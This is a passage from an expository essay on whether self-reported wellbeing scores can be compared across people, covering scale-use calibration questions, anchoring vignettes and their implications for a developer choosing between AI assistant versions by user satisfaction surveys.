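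Sen replied to Robbins that refusing all comparisons is just as hard to defend. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, even if we don't know how to match his utility to theirs point by point. In *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, Sen (1970) observed that people often make judgments that require some comparability but not full comparability, and he set out a range of assumptions between none and full. In his Nobel lecture, he also cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who doubted that we could understand much about other people's minds without comparing them with our own.

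A developer who refused to compare wellbeing across people could also almost never say that one version of an AI assistant was better than another. Economists who accepted Robbins's argument against such comparisons fell back on the Pareto principle, under which a change counts as an improvement only if nobody loses by it. Among several million users, almost any new version will leave somebody worse off.

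### What a shared scale adds

Robbins was writing about incomes, and Harsanyi's theorem uses numbers that come from choices, where the size of a unit is arbitrary. Survey answers contain more information. Cora and Dan each picked a number on the same scale, from 0 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). If they take the two ends to mean the same extremes and space the numbers evenly between them, a point is worth the same to both. They have some reason to do this, since a person who wants to be understood will try to use the scale as she expects others to use it.

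Shared labels are therefore evidence for a common unit, but they don't establish one. Cora may take "completely satisfied" to mean as satisfied as someone in her position can reasonably expect to be, while Dan may think of the most satisfied person who ever lived. If the distance from 0 to 10 covers three times as much wellbeing for him as for her, each of his points equals three of hers, as in the tripled row of the table, and neither of their answers would look unusual.

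Robbins would say that asking them has solved nothing. He is right that a single answer can't show what unit the person is using. But researchers can ask Cora and Dan questions that have the same true answer for both and compare their responses, and they have begun to measure differences in units this way. Sen points out that people in long-standing poverty or under oppression may learn to take pleasure in small things and want only what they can get. Even with a common unit, such a person could honestly report a 7 and still be badly deprived.

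The developer doesn't need the units to match exactly. X beats Y as long as each of Dan's points is worth less than two of Cora's, so rough evidence that people's units never differ by that much would be enough to choose X. How much difference the developer can tolerate depends on who gains and who loses. Suppose version B raises the answers of half the users by 0.30 points and lowers those of the other half by 0.20, which gives the average increase of 0.05 that led the developer to keep it. B is then better only if a point is worth less than one and a half times as much to the losers as to the gainers. If B had instead raised everyone's answer by 0.05, A could not be better, however much the units differed. The two versions' averages are the same in both cases, and since each user tried only one version, the developer can't see directly who would have done better with the other.

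## How people differ in their use of the scale

Experiments can partly answer whether one of Dan's points is worth three of Cora's. If both rate the darkness of the same grey circle from 0 to 100, and Cora answers 95 and Dan 65, the difference must come from their eyesight, their screens or their use of numbers. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, asked several thousand people questions like this and used the answers to correct the same people's wellbeing ratings.

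### A line for each person

In their model, two numbers describe how a person uses a scale. The shifter is how much higher or lower than average she reports for the same state. The stretcher, written β, is how many points her report moves when her state changes by what the average respondent would call one point. Across the population, shifters average 0 and stretchers average 1.

Since nobody can observe wellbeing directly, the researchers use the average respondent as their yardstick. A person's common-scale wellbeing, *w*, is what the average respondent would report if they were in her state. On a scale from 0 to 100, her own report is then:

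report = 60 + shifter + β × (*w* − 60) + error

Suppose Cora has a shifter of 5 and a stretcher of 1.5, while Dan has a shifter of −5 and a stretcher of 0.5. If both have a common-scale wellbeing of 70, Cora reports 80 and Dan reports 60. If both then improve to 80, Cora reports 95 and Dan reports 65. The same improvement adds 15 points to her report and 5 to his, so a one-point rise in his report reflects as much improvement as a three-point rise in hers.

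The 60 in the formula is rounded from an estimate of 59.9, the point on the scale where someone's shifter doesn't help predict their stretcher. If the researchers had measured shifters at the bottom of the scale instead, people who spread their answers widely would have tended to have low shifters. The error term covers mistakes in judging the state itself and in turning that judgement into a number, such as a slip of the slider.

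### Calibration questions

Estimating the line requires questions with the same true answer for everyone, which the researchers call calibration questions. They included them in the 2022 survey of American online workers that also produced the preference weights for aspects of life such as children's health. They kept the 3,358 respondents who passed their quality checks and answered the main demographic questions.

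Each person rated 33 aspects of their life over the past year on a slider from "Lowest level possible" to "Highest level possible". They also answered 18 calibration questions on the same slider. Nine were visual questions about the darkness of a circle, the curviness of a line and the size of a region on an invented continent. The other nine were vignettes about memory, access to information and crime, each briefly describing a situation to imagine as part of one's own life. The calibration questions came in sets of three, with a low, a middle and a high level in each set.

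Suppose three circles get average ratings of 40, 60 and 80. Cora rates them 35, 65 and 95, and Dan rates them 45, 55 and 65. Plotted against the averages, Cora's ratings lie on a line with a slope of 1.5, which is her stretcher, and Dan's lie on a line with a slope of 0.5, which is his. Where the average rating is 60, Cora's line is 5 points above it and Dan's is 5 points below, so their shifters are 5 and −5. Real answers contain errors, so the researchers fit the best line through each person's 18 ratings.

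Even 18 questions give only a rough estimate of how one person uses the scale. The typical standard error of a stretcher was 0.27, nearly as large as the true spread of stretchers across people. Calculating one person's wellbeing also requires dividing by her estimated stretcher, which can produce absurd results when the estimate is close to zero. Benjamin and colleagues therefore correct averages and other statistics for the whole sample. To correct a mean, they estimate how wellbeing varies with the stretcher, allowing for the imprecision of each person's estimate, and then average that relationship over the population.

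People who rated circles, lines and regions higher also tended to rate their own lives higher, though the correlation was only 0.12. How widely people spread their ratings on one set of questions also had a correlation of 0.12 with how widely they spread them on the other. With vignettes instead of pictures, the correlations were 0.39 for the level of ratings and 0.46 for their spread. The picture results, though weaker, are in some ways more persuasive evidence that people use the scale differently, because there is no obvious reason why a satisfying life would make a circle look darker.

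### How the method can fail

The method requires that people rank states in the same order and that their use of the scale differs only by a shift and a stretch. Ana and Ben don't meet this condition, because one cared more about health and the other about money, so they ranked lives differently. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge the problem and consider the condition more plausible for narrow questions, such as how well someone remembers things, than for life satisfaction.

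Straight lines fit the calibration data well, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00 when the researchers plotted one demographic group's average ratings against another's. But some individuals don't use the whole scale. Barrington Leigh (2024) studied respondents who use only a few focal values and found that education, and to a lesser extent income, predicts who does this. If someone only answers 0, 50 or 100, a small improvement in her life may leave her answer unchanged, while a slightly larger one moves it by 50 points.

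If Cora's ratings plotted against Dan's form a straight line, that doesn't show that either of them uses equal steps. The line would still be straight if everyone squeezed the top of the scale in the same way. The correction puts people on a common scale, but the steps of that scale could still be uneven.

Calibration questions must also describe the same thing to everyone. Pictures nearly do, apart from differences in eyesight and screen brightness. Vignettes leave gaps that respondents may fill with details from their own lives, so a person with a good job might imagine a better life than an unemployed person reading the same words. In the main survey, the researchers told people to fill the gaps this way. In a follow-up, they asked about "other people's lives" instead and found almost the same correlations with wellbeing, which suggests that respondents draw on their own lives whatever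 the instructions. The economist Angus Deaton has raised the related objection that people may be unable to imagine a situation very different from their own.

Even perfect calibration questions are useful only if people rate their lives the way they rate the calibration material. Using 388 calibration questions on 60 topics, which 701 people answered in the follow-up survey, the researchers estimated that about three fifths of the variation in scale use carried over from one topic to another. When they excluded the pictures and the vignettes on matters such as government corruption, this general share rose to about three quarters. Either people use numbers more consistently across the remaining vignettes, or filling in details that those vignettes omit distorts their ratings in a similar way. If the three-fifths estimate holds for life satisfaction, a correction based on general scale use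 would leave a substantial part of the variation in scale use uncorrected.

Errors must also be unrelated to people's wellbeing and to how widely they spread their answers across the scale. If satisfied people take a rosier view of every vignette, the method will treat this as generous use of numbers and lower their scores too far. A good mood that makes someone give higher numbers to everything is less of a problem, because it also raises her calibration answers, so the correction removes it.

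The economist Caspar Kaiser described this trade-off at a meeting in March 2026, according to The Unjournal's *Workshop Summary* (2026). Vignettes about life satisfaction are closest to the question researchers want to correct, but different people may interpret the same vignette differently. If people are asked to rate a circle instead, they all see roughly the same thing, but their ratings may have little to do with how they would rate a life.

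Correcting with vignettes may also remove some of the real differences in wellbeing that a developer wants to measure. Suppose a woman's satisfaction rises and falls more with her circumstances than other people's does. She will rate good and bad vignettes further apart than they do, which will register as a large stretcher, and the correction will shrink her reports. Sensitivity to circumstances can't produce a large stretcher in ratings of circles.

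### How much people differ

Among these respondents, shifters had a standard deviation of 7.87 points out of 100, and 95% of stretchers were between 0.4 and 1.6. The same improvement in wellbeing therefore adds four times as many points to the report of someone at the top of that range as to the report of someone at the bottom. The part of random error that comes from turning a judgement into a number had a standard deviation of about 16 points, twice that of the shifters.

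The demographic variables in the survey explained only 7% of the variance in shifters and 14% of the variance in stretchers. Unemployed people had stretchers about 0.13 larger than otherwise similar full-time employees. A developer who knew a user's age, income and job could therefore predict little about how that user fills in a scale.

These habits last for at least a few weeks. When 2,472 of the respondents answered the calibration questions again, typically seven weeks later, about 55% of the variance in shifters (how high people place their answers) and 89% of the variance in stretchers (how widely they spread them) had persisted.

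The researchers tested their correction on height and weight, which people can report both in ordinary units and on a 0–100 slider. If the two reports of height agreed perfectly, a difference of one standard deviation in feet and inches would go with a difference of one standard deviation on the slider. The figure was 0.49 before correction and 0.85 after. For weight, it rose from 0.40 to 0.91. This is good evidence that the method removes unwanted variation, but the correction also removes random error, so not all of the gain comes from fixing differences in scale use.

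The developer's question uses a 0–10 scale without a slider. Benjamin and colleagues compared people's calibration ratings with their wellbeing answers on eight common response formats, including 0–10 scales, and found positive correlations of between 0.16 and 0.54 on all of them, so people evidently differ in how they use shorter scales too.

### Which results the correction changed

Correcting for general scale use had little effect on most estimates of how people's characteristics relate to life satisfaction, but it had more effect on the estimates for freedom from anxiety. The figures below show the difference in points on the 0–100 scale associated with each characteristic, holding the others constant.

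| Characteristic | Life satisfaction, raw | Life satisfaction, corrected | Freedom from anxiety, raw | Freedom from anxiety, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married | 9.7 | 8.9 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| Unemployed | −8.3 | −9.2 | −7.7 | −7.0 |
| One unit of log income | 5.1 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| College degree | 2.1 | 1.3 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| One step up in religious attendance | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

Differences in scale use affect group comparisons of anxiety more than those of life satisfaction because typical answers fall on different parts of the scale. Demographic groups use the scale in much the same way around 66, the average for life satisfaction, but less so around 54, the average for freedom from anxiety. For example, regular churchgoers gave higher ratings than other people to calibration questions around that lower level, which accounted for half of their apparent advantage on anxiety.

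Estimates of inequality changed most. The variance of life satisfaction fell from 662 to 274 in the researchers' preferred estimate, and it also fell by more than half for happiness, feeling that one's activities are worthwhile, and freedom from anxiety. About four fifths of the reduction came from removing random error and one fifth from correcting for differences in scale use. The researchers couldn't measure random error in the wellbeing answers directly, so they assumed it was as large as in the calibration answers. On these figures, a company that reports an effect in standard deviations of raw answers would understate it by a factor of about 1.5.

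Kaiser and another wellbeing researcher, Alberto Prati, evaluated the paper in 2025 for The Unjournal, an organisation that commissions public evaluations of research. Their assessments appear in The Unjournal's *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, which has the same title as the paper. Each gave the paper 95 out of 100 overall. Kaiser gave the evidence for its claims 80 and asked for more diverse and reliable samples and for comparisons with older correction methods. Prati gave the evidence 95 but worried that nobody knew how well the method would work with only two or three calibration questions, which is all that most surveys have room for. The research team promised to consider that question in a revised paper.

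They presented results from the new version at the March 2026 workshop. It draws on about 10,000 members of the Understanding America Study, a nationally representative internet panel, and uses three vignettes and three visual questions. This time, correction did change the results for life satisfaction. With vignettes about life satisfaction itself, the coefficient on log income rose from 3.65 to 5.93, and the coefficient on unemployment went from −5.83 to −7.21. In his *Comments on* the paper (2026), Kaiser had described the modest changes in the earlier results as good news for the field if the pattern held broadly, but the new figures suggest that it may not.

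The income coefficient must have risen because richer respondents rated the same vignettes lower than otherwise similar poorer respondents did. Richer people may hold the lives described to a higher standard. The change can't be explained by people filling gaps in the vignettes with their own circumstances, since that should have led richer respondents to give higher ratings.

Two of the researchers told the workshop that correction could change the estimated money value of having a job by a factor of five. The coefficients they showed imply a much smaller change. Unemployment matters 1.6 times as much as one unit of log income in the raw data and 1.2 times as much after correction.

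### What a developer maximizes

The model shows exactly how the mean report differs from mean wellbeing. When we average the formula over everyone, shifters and errors drop out because each averages zero. What remains is 60 plus the average of β × (*w* − 60). The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures whether two things tend to rise together. Since the average stretcher is 1:

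mean report = mean wellbeing + Cov(β, *w*)

For life satisfaction, Benjamin and colleagues estimate this covariance at about −0.9 points out of 100. People with larger stretchers tend to be worse off, so the raw mean is slightly too low. On a 0–10 scale the discrepancy is 0.09, nearly twice the 0.05 gap that led the developer to keep version B.

A randomized test removes that discrepancy because it is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Fixed shifters cancel for the same reason. With 25,000 answers per version, chance differences in shifters would typically change the gap between versions by less than 0.01 points on a 0–10 scale.

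Stretchers don't cancel. If an update changes a user's wellbeing by Δ*w*, it changes her report by β × Δ*w*, and averaging over users gives:

measured effect = average Δ*w* + Cov(β, Δ*w*)

The measured effect is therefore too large if people with large stretchers gain more than others, and too small if they gain less. Randomization ensures that the users of both versions have similar mixes of stretchers, but how much people gain from an update may still be related to their stretchers. Benjamin and colleagues make the same point about experiments in general, and add that even this result assumes that the treatment doesn't change how people use the scale.

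Suppose half the users have a stretcher of 1.5 and the other half 0.5. The developer tests two updates against the current assistant. Update A raises only the first half's wellbeing, by 4 points, and update B raises only the second half's, by 8 points.

| | Users with β = 1.5 | Users with β = 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update A: change in wellbeing | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Update A: change in reports | 6 | 0 | 3 |
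| Update B: change in wellbeing | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Update B: change in reports | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The developer would choose A because it raises the average report by 3 points and B raises it by 2, even though B raises average wellbeing twice as much as A does.

Real differences would usually be less extreme. An update that helps everyone equally produces no distortion, because its benefits don't vary with the stretcher. When benefits do vary, the distortion equals the correlation between benefits and stretchers multiplied by the standard deviation of each. Stretchers have a standard deviation of 0.29. If users' gains and losses had a standard deviation of 6 points and a correlation of 0.3 with stretchers, the distortion would be about half a point out of 100. This is about 0.05 on the 0–10 scale, the same as the advantage the developer measured for B, so the distortion could account for that entire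 advantage. Nobody has measured such a correlation for an AI system.

The same estimates help with the case in which half the users gain 0.30 points from version B and the other half lose 0.20. B is better only if a loser's point is worth less than 1.5 times a gainer's. Stretchers differ too little by employment status to reverse the result if one half is employed and the other unemployed. But suppose the gainers were the half of users with the largest stretchers. If stretchers follow a bell curve, they would average about 1.23 among gainers and 0.77 among losers. A loser's point would then be worth roughly 1.6 times a gainer's, and B would do slightly more harm than good. Such perfect sorting is unlikely in a single test, but a developer who tries hundreds of updates and keeps those with the highest reports will tend to pick ones that benefit users with large stretchers, even without intending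 to.

Differences in how people use the scale matter when the developer has to weigh one user's gain against another's loss, but not when the developer chooses separately for each user. Any positive stretcher preserves the direction of change, so if Dan reports more under one version than another, and his use of the scale and his errors are the same under both, he is better off under the first. In practice, a single user's reports contain so much random error that the developer would have to ask him many times before choosing for him.

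A developer could also put calibration questions into the survey and compare corrected means. Two questions are enough to fit a line for each person, though Prati's question about accuracy becomes pressing with so few. If users of both versions answered them, the developer could see whether an update had changed how people use the scale. Kaiser told the workshop that "we know nothing about interventions" and their effect on scale use, since nearly all the evidence comes from surveys without a treatment. According to the Unjournal, he suggested that researchers start asking calibration questions in randomized trials.

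### Helping the lowest scorers first

Fixed shifters cancel when a developer compares average changes, but they distort comparisons of people's levels. Suppose the developer can offer extra help to only some users and starts with those who report the lowest scores. Eve's common-scale wellbeing is 50 and Finn's is 60. Both have a stretcher of 1, but Eve's shifter is 8 and Finn's is −8, each about one standard deviation from average. Eve reports 58 and Finn reports 52, so the developer helps Finn first, although Eve is worse off.

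Milder ways of favouring people with low scores have the same problem. Suppose the target is the sum of the square roots of everyone's answers, and the developer can raise either Eve's or Finn's wellbeing by 6 points. Helping Finn adds more to the total calculated from their reports (0.40 versus 0.38), but helping Eve adds more to the total calculated from their common-scale wellbeing (0.41 versus 0.38). A target such as "fewer users below 50" has this problem too, because shifters affect who counts as below 50.

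Stretchers also influence who reports the lowest wellbeing. Two people with a wellbeing of 50 and no shifter would report 45 and 55 if their stretchers were 1.5 and 0.5. Random error has a larger effect than stretchers or shifters. If shifters and errors are unrelated to wellbeing, the variance estimates for life satisfaction imply that a user who reports 26 points below average is typically only about 11 points below average in wellbeing. Asking repeatedly would average out the random errors, but more than half of the variance in shifters would remain after seven weeks.

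The developer can't easily correct each person's score, because individual estimates were too imprecise even with 18 calibration questions. It could estimate the average shifter for a group, such as unemployed users, and direct help to the groups that are worst off after correction. But most differences in shifters are within groups, so the developer would still miss people like Eve, who are doing badly in a group that is doing well.

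## Anchoring vignettes: correcting reports with a shared yardstick

When a user rates her life 7, the developer can also ask her to rate someone else's. King, Murray and colleagues (2004) turned this idea into a survey method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, almost twenty years before Benjamin and his colleagues had people rate grey circles. Respondents rate themselves and then, on the same scale, several hypothetical people described in short passages called anchoring vignettes.

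A European survey of people aged 50 and over used two such descriptions. John is 63 and lost his wife two years ago. His children and grandchildren visit regularly, but he has no money for extras and had to stop working because of heart problems. Carry is a 72-year-old widow with arthritis. She owns her house, has a large circle of friends and plays bridge twice a week. Everyone reads the same description of John, so differences in how people rate him should reveal differences in how they use the scale.

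### Placing an answer among the vignettes

Suppose two users, Gina and Hugo, both rate their own lives 7. Gina gives John a 4 and Carry a 6, while Hugo gives John an 8 and Carry a 9. The simplest correction throws away the numbers and keeps only where each person stands among the vignettes:

| Position | Own rating is | Who is there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below John's | Hugo |
| 2 | equal to John's | |
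| 3 | between John's and Carry's | |
| 4 | equal to Carry's | |
| 5 | above Carry's | Gina |

Their identical 7s are at opposite ends. Each extra vignette adds two positions, so five vignettes give eleven. But a user who gives 7 to herself, John and Carry could be anywhere from position 2 to position 4, and King and colleagues treat someone who ranks the vignettes in the wrong order as if she had tied them. Vignettes also need to be close to where people place themselves. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, gives the example of a vignette about someone who can run 500 miles in a day, which would be useless for measuring anyone's mobility.

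The positions are ordinal, so the developer can't average them. To get a number with even steps, King and colleagues describe a formula that requires each person's ratings to follow a straight line:

corrected level = (own rating − John's rating) / (Carry's rating − John's rating)

This puts John at 0 and Carry at 1 for everybody. Gina scores 1.5 and Hugo −1. This is the shift-and-stretch correction with only two calibration questions, so it also fails when someone rates John and Carry almost equally.

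### Thresholds that differ between people

Most applications use a statistical model instead. King and colleagues explain it using age as an example. Suppose a survey asked people whether they were children, young adults, middle-aged or elderly. In a country where few people live past 60, "elderly" might begin at 40. Someone who saw only the answers could easily conclude that this country had an older population than a country where people live longer.

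The model treats satisfaction as a position on a line, which thresholds divide into categories such as "satisfied" and "very satisfied". A person perceives her own position with some random error and reports the category it falls into. Both her position and her thresholds may depend on characteristics such as her age, education and country:

position = *Xβ*

first threshold = *Vγ*₁

each later threshold = the one before it + exp(*Vγₖ*)

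Here *X* and *V* are lists of characteristics, usually the same ones, and *β* and the *γ*s are the effects to estimate. (This *β* is unrelated to the stretcher.) The exponential is always positive, so the thresholds stay in order.

If Danes report more satisfaction than Italians, they may be more satisfied with their lives or have lower thresholds, and self-ratings alone can't separate the two. The model separates them by assuming that John's level of satisfaction is the same for all respondents. If Danes also rate John higher, the model attributes that difference to their thresholds and treats any remaining gap in self-ratings as a difference in satisfaction.

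This means only some respondents need to rate vignettes. The guide estimates that it may be enough to ask each of four vignettes to a quarter of the respondents, which adds one question per person. But this depends on having characteristics that predict people's thresholds, and demographics predicted little about how Benjamin and colleagues' respondents used the scale. A model of this kind can correct for differences in how Danes and Italians use the scale, but not for differences between Gina and Hugo if they have the same age, job and nationality.

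### Two assumptions

The correction depends on what King and colleagues call response consistency, which means that a person uses the scale in the same way for herself as for the people in the vignettes. Someone with an inferiority complex might judge her own life by a stricter standard than John's, and her corrected rating would then be wrong.

It also depends on vignette equivalence, which means that, apart from random error, everyone must see the same level of satisfaction in John's life, even if they attach different numbers to it. This can fail in ways that researchers don't foresee. King and colleagues considered describing a very healthy person as one who could run 20 kilometres, until interviews in sub-Saharan Africa showed that some people thought anyone who would consider running that far must be peculiar or mentally ill.

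Vignette equivalence also assumes that people don't differ in what they value the way Ana and Ben do. If John had money and bad health, Ben, who cares more about money, would rate him higher than Ana would. The model would wrongly attribute this difference to Ben using higher numbers for the same level of wellbeing.

### Comparisons that changed

King and colleagues tried the method on political influence in China and Mexico. *Are Americans Really Less Happy With Their Incomes?* (Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest, 2011) applied it to satisfaction with household income, and *Do Danes and Italians Rate Life Satisfaction in the Same Way?* (Angelini, Cavapozzi and colleagues, 2011) applied it to life satisfaction in ten European countries. *Reversing the gender gap in happiness* (Montgomery, 2022) used it to compare the happiness of men and women around the world.

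| Comparison | Sample | Raw gap | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say in government, China and Mexico | 430 Chinese and 551 Mexicans, 2002 | China higher by 0.67 standard deviations | Mexico higher by 0.36 |
| Satisfied with income, Netherlands and US | Dutch panel of about 2,250 households; 1,113 Americans, 2006–07 | 64% and 46% | 46% and 43%, with both on the American scale |
| Satisfied with life, Denmark and Italy | 5,606 people aged 50 and over in ten countries, 2006–07 | Over 90% and just over 60% | No significant difference |
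| Life satisfaction, women and men | 102 countries, 2011–14 | Women higher by about 0.03 | Men higher by about 0.015 |

The comparison of China and Mexico is the most convincing reversal, because there was good reason to doubt the raw answers. Mexicans had recently voted their ruling party out of office in an election that observers considered free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China. Yet Chinese respondents said they had more say in what the government did than Mexican respondents did. One vignette described Moses, who lacks clean drinking water, can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and "suffers in silence". Forty per cent of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his. They had reported more influence than Mexicans because they used "a little" and "some" for much lower levels of it.

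Kapteyn and colleagues asked people how satisfied a married couple with two children would be on various incomes. At the median income of the respondent's own country, 37% of the Dutch but 26% of the Americans thought the family would be satisfied or very satisfied. The researchers then simulated how the Dutch would have rated their own incomes with American thresholds, and the gap between the two countries' ratings almost disappeared. Correcting for thresholds also raised the estimated effect of income on Americans' satisfaction by about two fifths, because richer Americans had a higher threshold for calling an income very satisfactory.

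The European differences in scale use were larger still. Nearly 80% of Danes considered Carry satisfied or very satisfied, compared with fewer than 40% of the French. After correction, the Netherlands replaced Denmark at the top of the ranking, the Czech Republic replaced Italy at the bottom, and France moved above Denmark. Angelini and colleagues note that the new order is closer to the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy; the rank correlation rose from 0.58 to 0.90. This is weaker support for the correction than it appears, because eight of the ten countries had index values between 0.940 and 0.958, so much of their order depends on tiny differences. Also, a developer who thought such indicators could establish how satisfied people are would not need to survey them.

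The gender result involves much smaller numbers. Gallup's *Research Demystifies the Gender Gap in Life Satisfaction* reports that women rated all six of the study's vignettes higher than men did, whether the vignette described a man or a woman. Montgomery's account for the USC Schaeffer Center puts the average difference at about 0.04, close to the gap between women's and men's self-ratings. The figures in the table come from an earlier version of the study, in which Montgomery found that correction changed the gap by about 150%, to −0.015, which implies a raw gap of about 0.03.

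Women rated all six vignettes higher than men did, which counts against the idea that they simply value different things in life. If they cared more than men about family and less about money, they should have rated some vignettes higher and others lower. But women may judge other people more kindly, or see more good in the same circumstances. If such reasons account for even 0.015 of the 0.04, the corrected gap disappears. Denmark's lead over Italy would be much harder to restore in this way.

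### Testing the assumptions

Researchers can best check the method when they know the right answer from another source. King and colleagues asked people in China and Slovakia how much difficulty they had recognizing someone across a road, and gave a random half of them an eye test. The test showed that the Chinese respondents had considerably worse sight. On average, a person with normal vision could make out at 10.8 metres what the Chinese respondents could make out at 6 metres, compared with 8.0 metres for the Slovaks. The raw answers showed no difference between the countries, while the corrected answers agreed with the eye test. Angelini and colleagues also cite work by van Soest and co-authors in which vignettes brought people's descriptions of their drinking closer to the number of drinks they had.

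The evidence for response consistency is strongest for things that can be tested objectively, such as eyesight, where a developer least needs vignettes. Life satisfaction has no such test, so Angelini and colleagues checked consistency another way. If people use the scale consistently, someone whose life is just like John's should give themselves and John the same rating. The researchers therefore selected respondents who resembled John more and more closely, ending with widowed men aged 55 to 65 who had children and grandchildren, no job, middling income and wealth, and no serious physical limitations. The correlation between people's ratings of themselves and of John rose from 0.09 in the loosest match to 0.80 in the closest. This is encouraging, but the closest match included very few people.

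Evidence from another comparison points the other way. In *Life Satisfaction*, Kapteyn, Smith and van Soest asked Dutch and American respondents to rate their own lives and vignettes covering areas such as family, health and income. Blackman (2009), in *New Article*, reproduces their finding that people in both countries treated marriage as irrelevant when they judged the vignettes, although it mattered for their own satisfaction. Perhaps happier people are more likely to marry, in which case the respondents may have judged correctly that marriage itself adds little. But if people judging other lives ignore something that affects their own satisfaction, vignette ratings and self-ratings don't measure quite the same thing.

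Vignette equivalence is easier to test, but the usual checks are weak. In every country Angelini and colleagues studied, at least 89% of respondents ordered John and Carry in line with the overall ranking. Respondents would agree on this order even if the French saw both lives as bleaker than the Danes did, by the same amount. Montgomery also tested the assumption and reported in a World Economic Forum article (2016) that it held.

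Teresa Bago d'Uva and co-authors devised a stricter test, which Kapteyn and colleagues applied to their income data. In the standard model, a respondent's characteristics affect her thresholds but not how she perceives a vignette. The test lets them also affect how she perceives every vignette except one, which serves as the benchmark. If equivalence holds, this change should improve the model's fit only by chance. For the income vignettes, the test statistic was 266, far above the 5% critical value of 96, so Kapteyn and colleagues rejected equivalence. They report that Bago d'Uva and her co-authors had also rejected it for vignettes about mobility and cognition.

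Kapteyn and colleagues then checked how much the failure mattered. They corrected the Dutch answers using only the highest-income vignette, then using only the lowest. On the American scale, 48% of Dutch respondents were satisfied with their income under one correction and 42% under the other, compared with about 44% of Americans. The main finding held in both cases. The researchers suggest that people from different social groups within a country often read the vignettes differently, whereas similar people in the two countries read them in much the same way. So the method may be safer for comparing Dutch and American users than for comparing rich and poor users in one city.

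Even this test has to assume that Americans and the Dutch see one vignette the same way. If Americans saw every family in the survey as worse off than the Dutch did, regardless of the family's income, the vignettes would give consistent results and the model would attribute the whole difference to thresholds.

### What people add to John's life

Angus Deaton's doubts about vignettes concern this kind of shared error. Benjamin and colleagues cite him among critics who question whether people's vignette ratings are comparable, since some people feel more empathy for a hypothetical person than others do. A respondent who has never been ill may also have little idea what John's heart problems are like.

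The 2009 guide deals with part of this through wording. It advises against asking people to imagine themselves in a bad situation, such as being paralysed, because in many cultures they answer superstitiously or too optimistically, which makes their answers less reliable. It recommends describing a named stranger instead. Benjamin and colleagues, by contrast, had people imagine each situation as part of their own lives, so even supporters of calibration disagree about how to write the questions.

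A vignette about a stranger leaves out details that respondents might fill in by guessing. According to the guide, people assume a questionnaire has given them all the information they need, so they don't have to guess. But the follow-up survey by Benjamin and colleagues suggests that respondents draw on their own lives even when asked about other people's.

King and colleagues wanted respondents to picture someone just like themselves in every way the vignette leaves open. This is sensible for narrow topics, where differences in what people imagine do no harm. Whether Moses enjoys his work or gets on with his sister has no bearing on how much say he has in government. But nearly everything about John affects how satisfied he is with his life, so if respondents give him their own friends, neighbourhood and temperament, each of them is rating a different life.

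This error predictably shrinks the estimated gap between happier and less happy users. Suppose two users use numbers identically, and one has a wellbeing of 80 out of 100 and the other 60. The happier one imagines John in a friendly street like her own and gives him 50. The other imagines him alone in a flat and gives him 40. The correction treats this 10-point difference as generous scoring by the happier user, so it reduces the estimated gap between them from 20 points to 10.

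Defenders can reply that the raw answers are biased too, an argument the guide makes with algebra. Let *s* be how much scale use distorts one group's self-ratings relative to another group's, and *v* how much anything distorts its vignette ratings. Raw answers are wrong by *s*, and corrected answers by *s* − *v*. The correction helps whenever *s* − *v* is closer to zero than *s* is. According to the guide, this should normally be true because the same people, with the same habits, answer both kinds of question.

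This reply is stronger when *s* is larger. The condition holds whenever *v* has the same sign as *s* and is less than twice as large. If Italians understate their own satisfaction by 10 points compared with Danes, correction improves the comparison if they underrate John by between 0 and 20 points, which leaves plenty of room for misreading the vignette. If women overstate theirs by half a point compared with men, the range is only 0 to 1, and a small difference in sympathy for John could mean that correction makes the comparison worse.

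### Correcting the developer's target

In the developer's experiment, random assignment already keeps *s* close to zero unless a version changes how people use the scale, so subtracting vignette ratings would mostly add noise. Vignettes are more useful for comparing different groups of users. If a developer with customers in Denmark and Italy looked only at raw scores, it would focus on the Italians. Angelini and colleagues' results suggest this would be a mistake, at least among older people.

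A corrected target also requires the developer to choose whose scale to use. Angelini and colleagues calculated how respondents in all ten countries would have answered with Danish thresholds, and more than 95% in every country counted as satisfied. With Italian thresholds, the figures were 97% for Swedes, 92% for the French, about 60% for Poles and lower still for Czechs. The underlying estimates of satisfaction are the same in both calculations. But a developer whose target is the share of satisfied users would find almost nothing left to improve if it used the Danish scale, and a large problem in Poland and the Czech Republic if it used the Italian one.

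Averaging the model's underlying positions avoids that choice, but the result then depends on the model's assumption that errors follow a bell curve. Survey answers fall into only a few categories, so they aren't enough to test this assumption fully. Such assumptions can affect which of two groups ranks higher, even when everyone uses the scale the same way.

A corrected score, unlike a raw one, can also rise because the user rates the vignettes lower. Suppose a user rates herself 7, John 6 and Carry 8, which puts her in position 3. After three months with version B she still rates herself 7, but now rates John 4 and Carry 6, which moves her to position 5. Her life may have improved while her standards rose, leaving her own rating at 7. Or the assistant may have left her life as it was and made her less sympathetic towards people like John. Her answers are the same in both cases, so a developer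 who rewards the corrected score would reward both.

For comparing countries on a specific topic such as income, vignettes give the developer a better measure than raw scores, even though their assumptions don't hold exactly. For overall life satisfaction, they avoid the doubtful assumption that people use numbers the same way, but only by assuming that people see other lives the same way, which is also doubtful. The developer would do better to use vignettes as a check than to build them into the target. If B beats A on both raw and corrected scores, differences in scale use are less likely to explain its lead. If the two scores disagree, the developer can see whether users changed their ratings of themselves or of John, and interview some of them before deciding which version to keep.

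## When the ranking of two groups can be reversed

Even if the vignettes had worked perfectly, so that all users with the same level of satisfaction gave the same answer, the developer might still be unable to tell which of two groups was better off on average. Bond and Lang (2019) argue in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* that answers in a few ordered categories almost never settle that question. Their argument applies directly to the developer's test, which compares users of version A with users of version B.

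### What an answer leaves open

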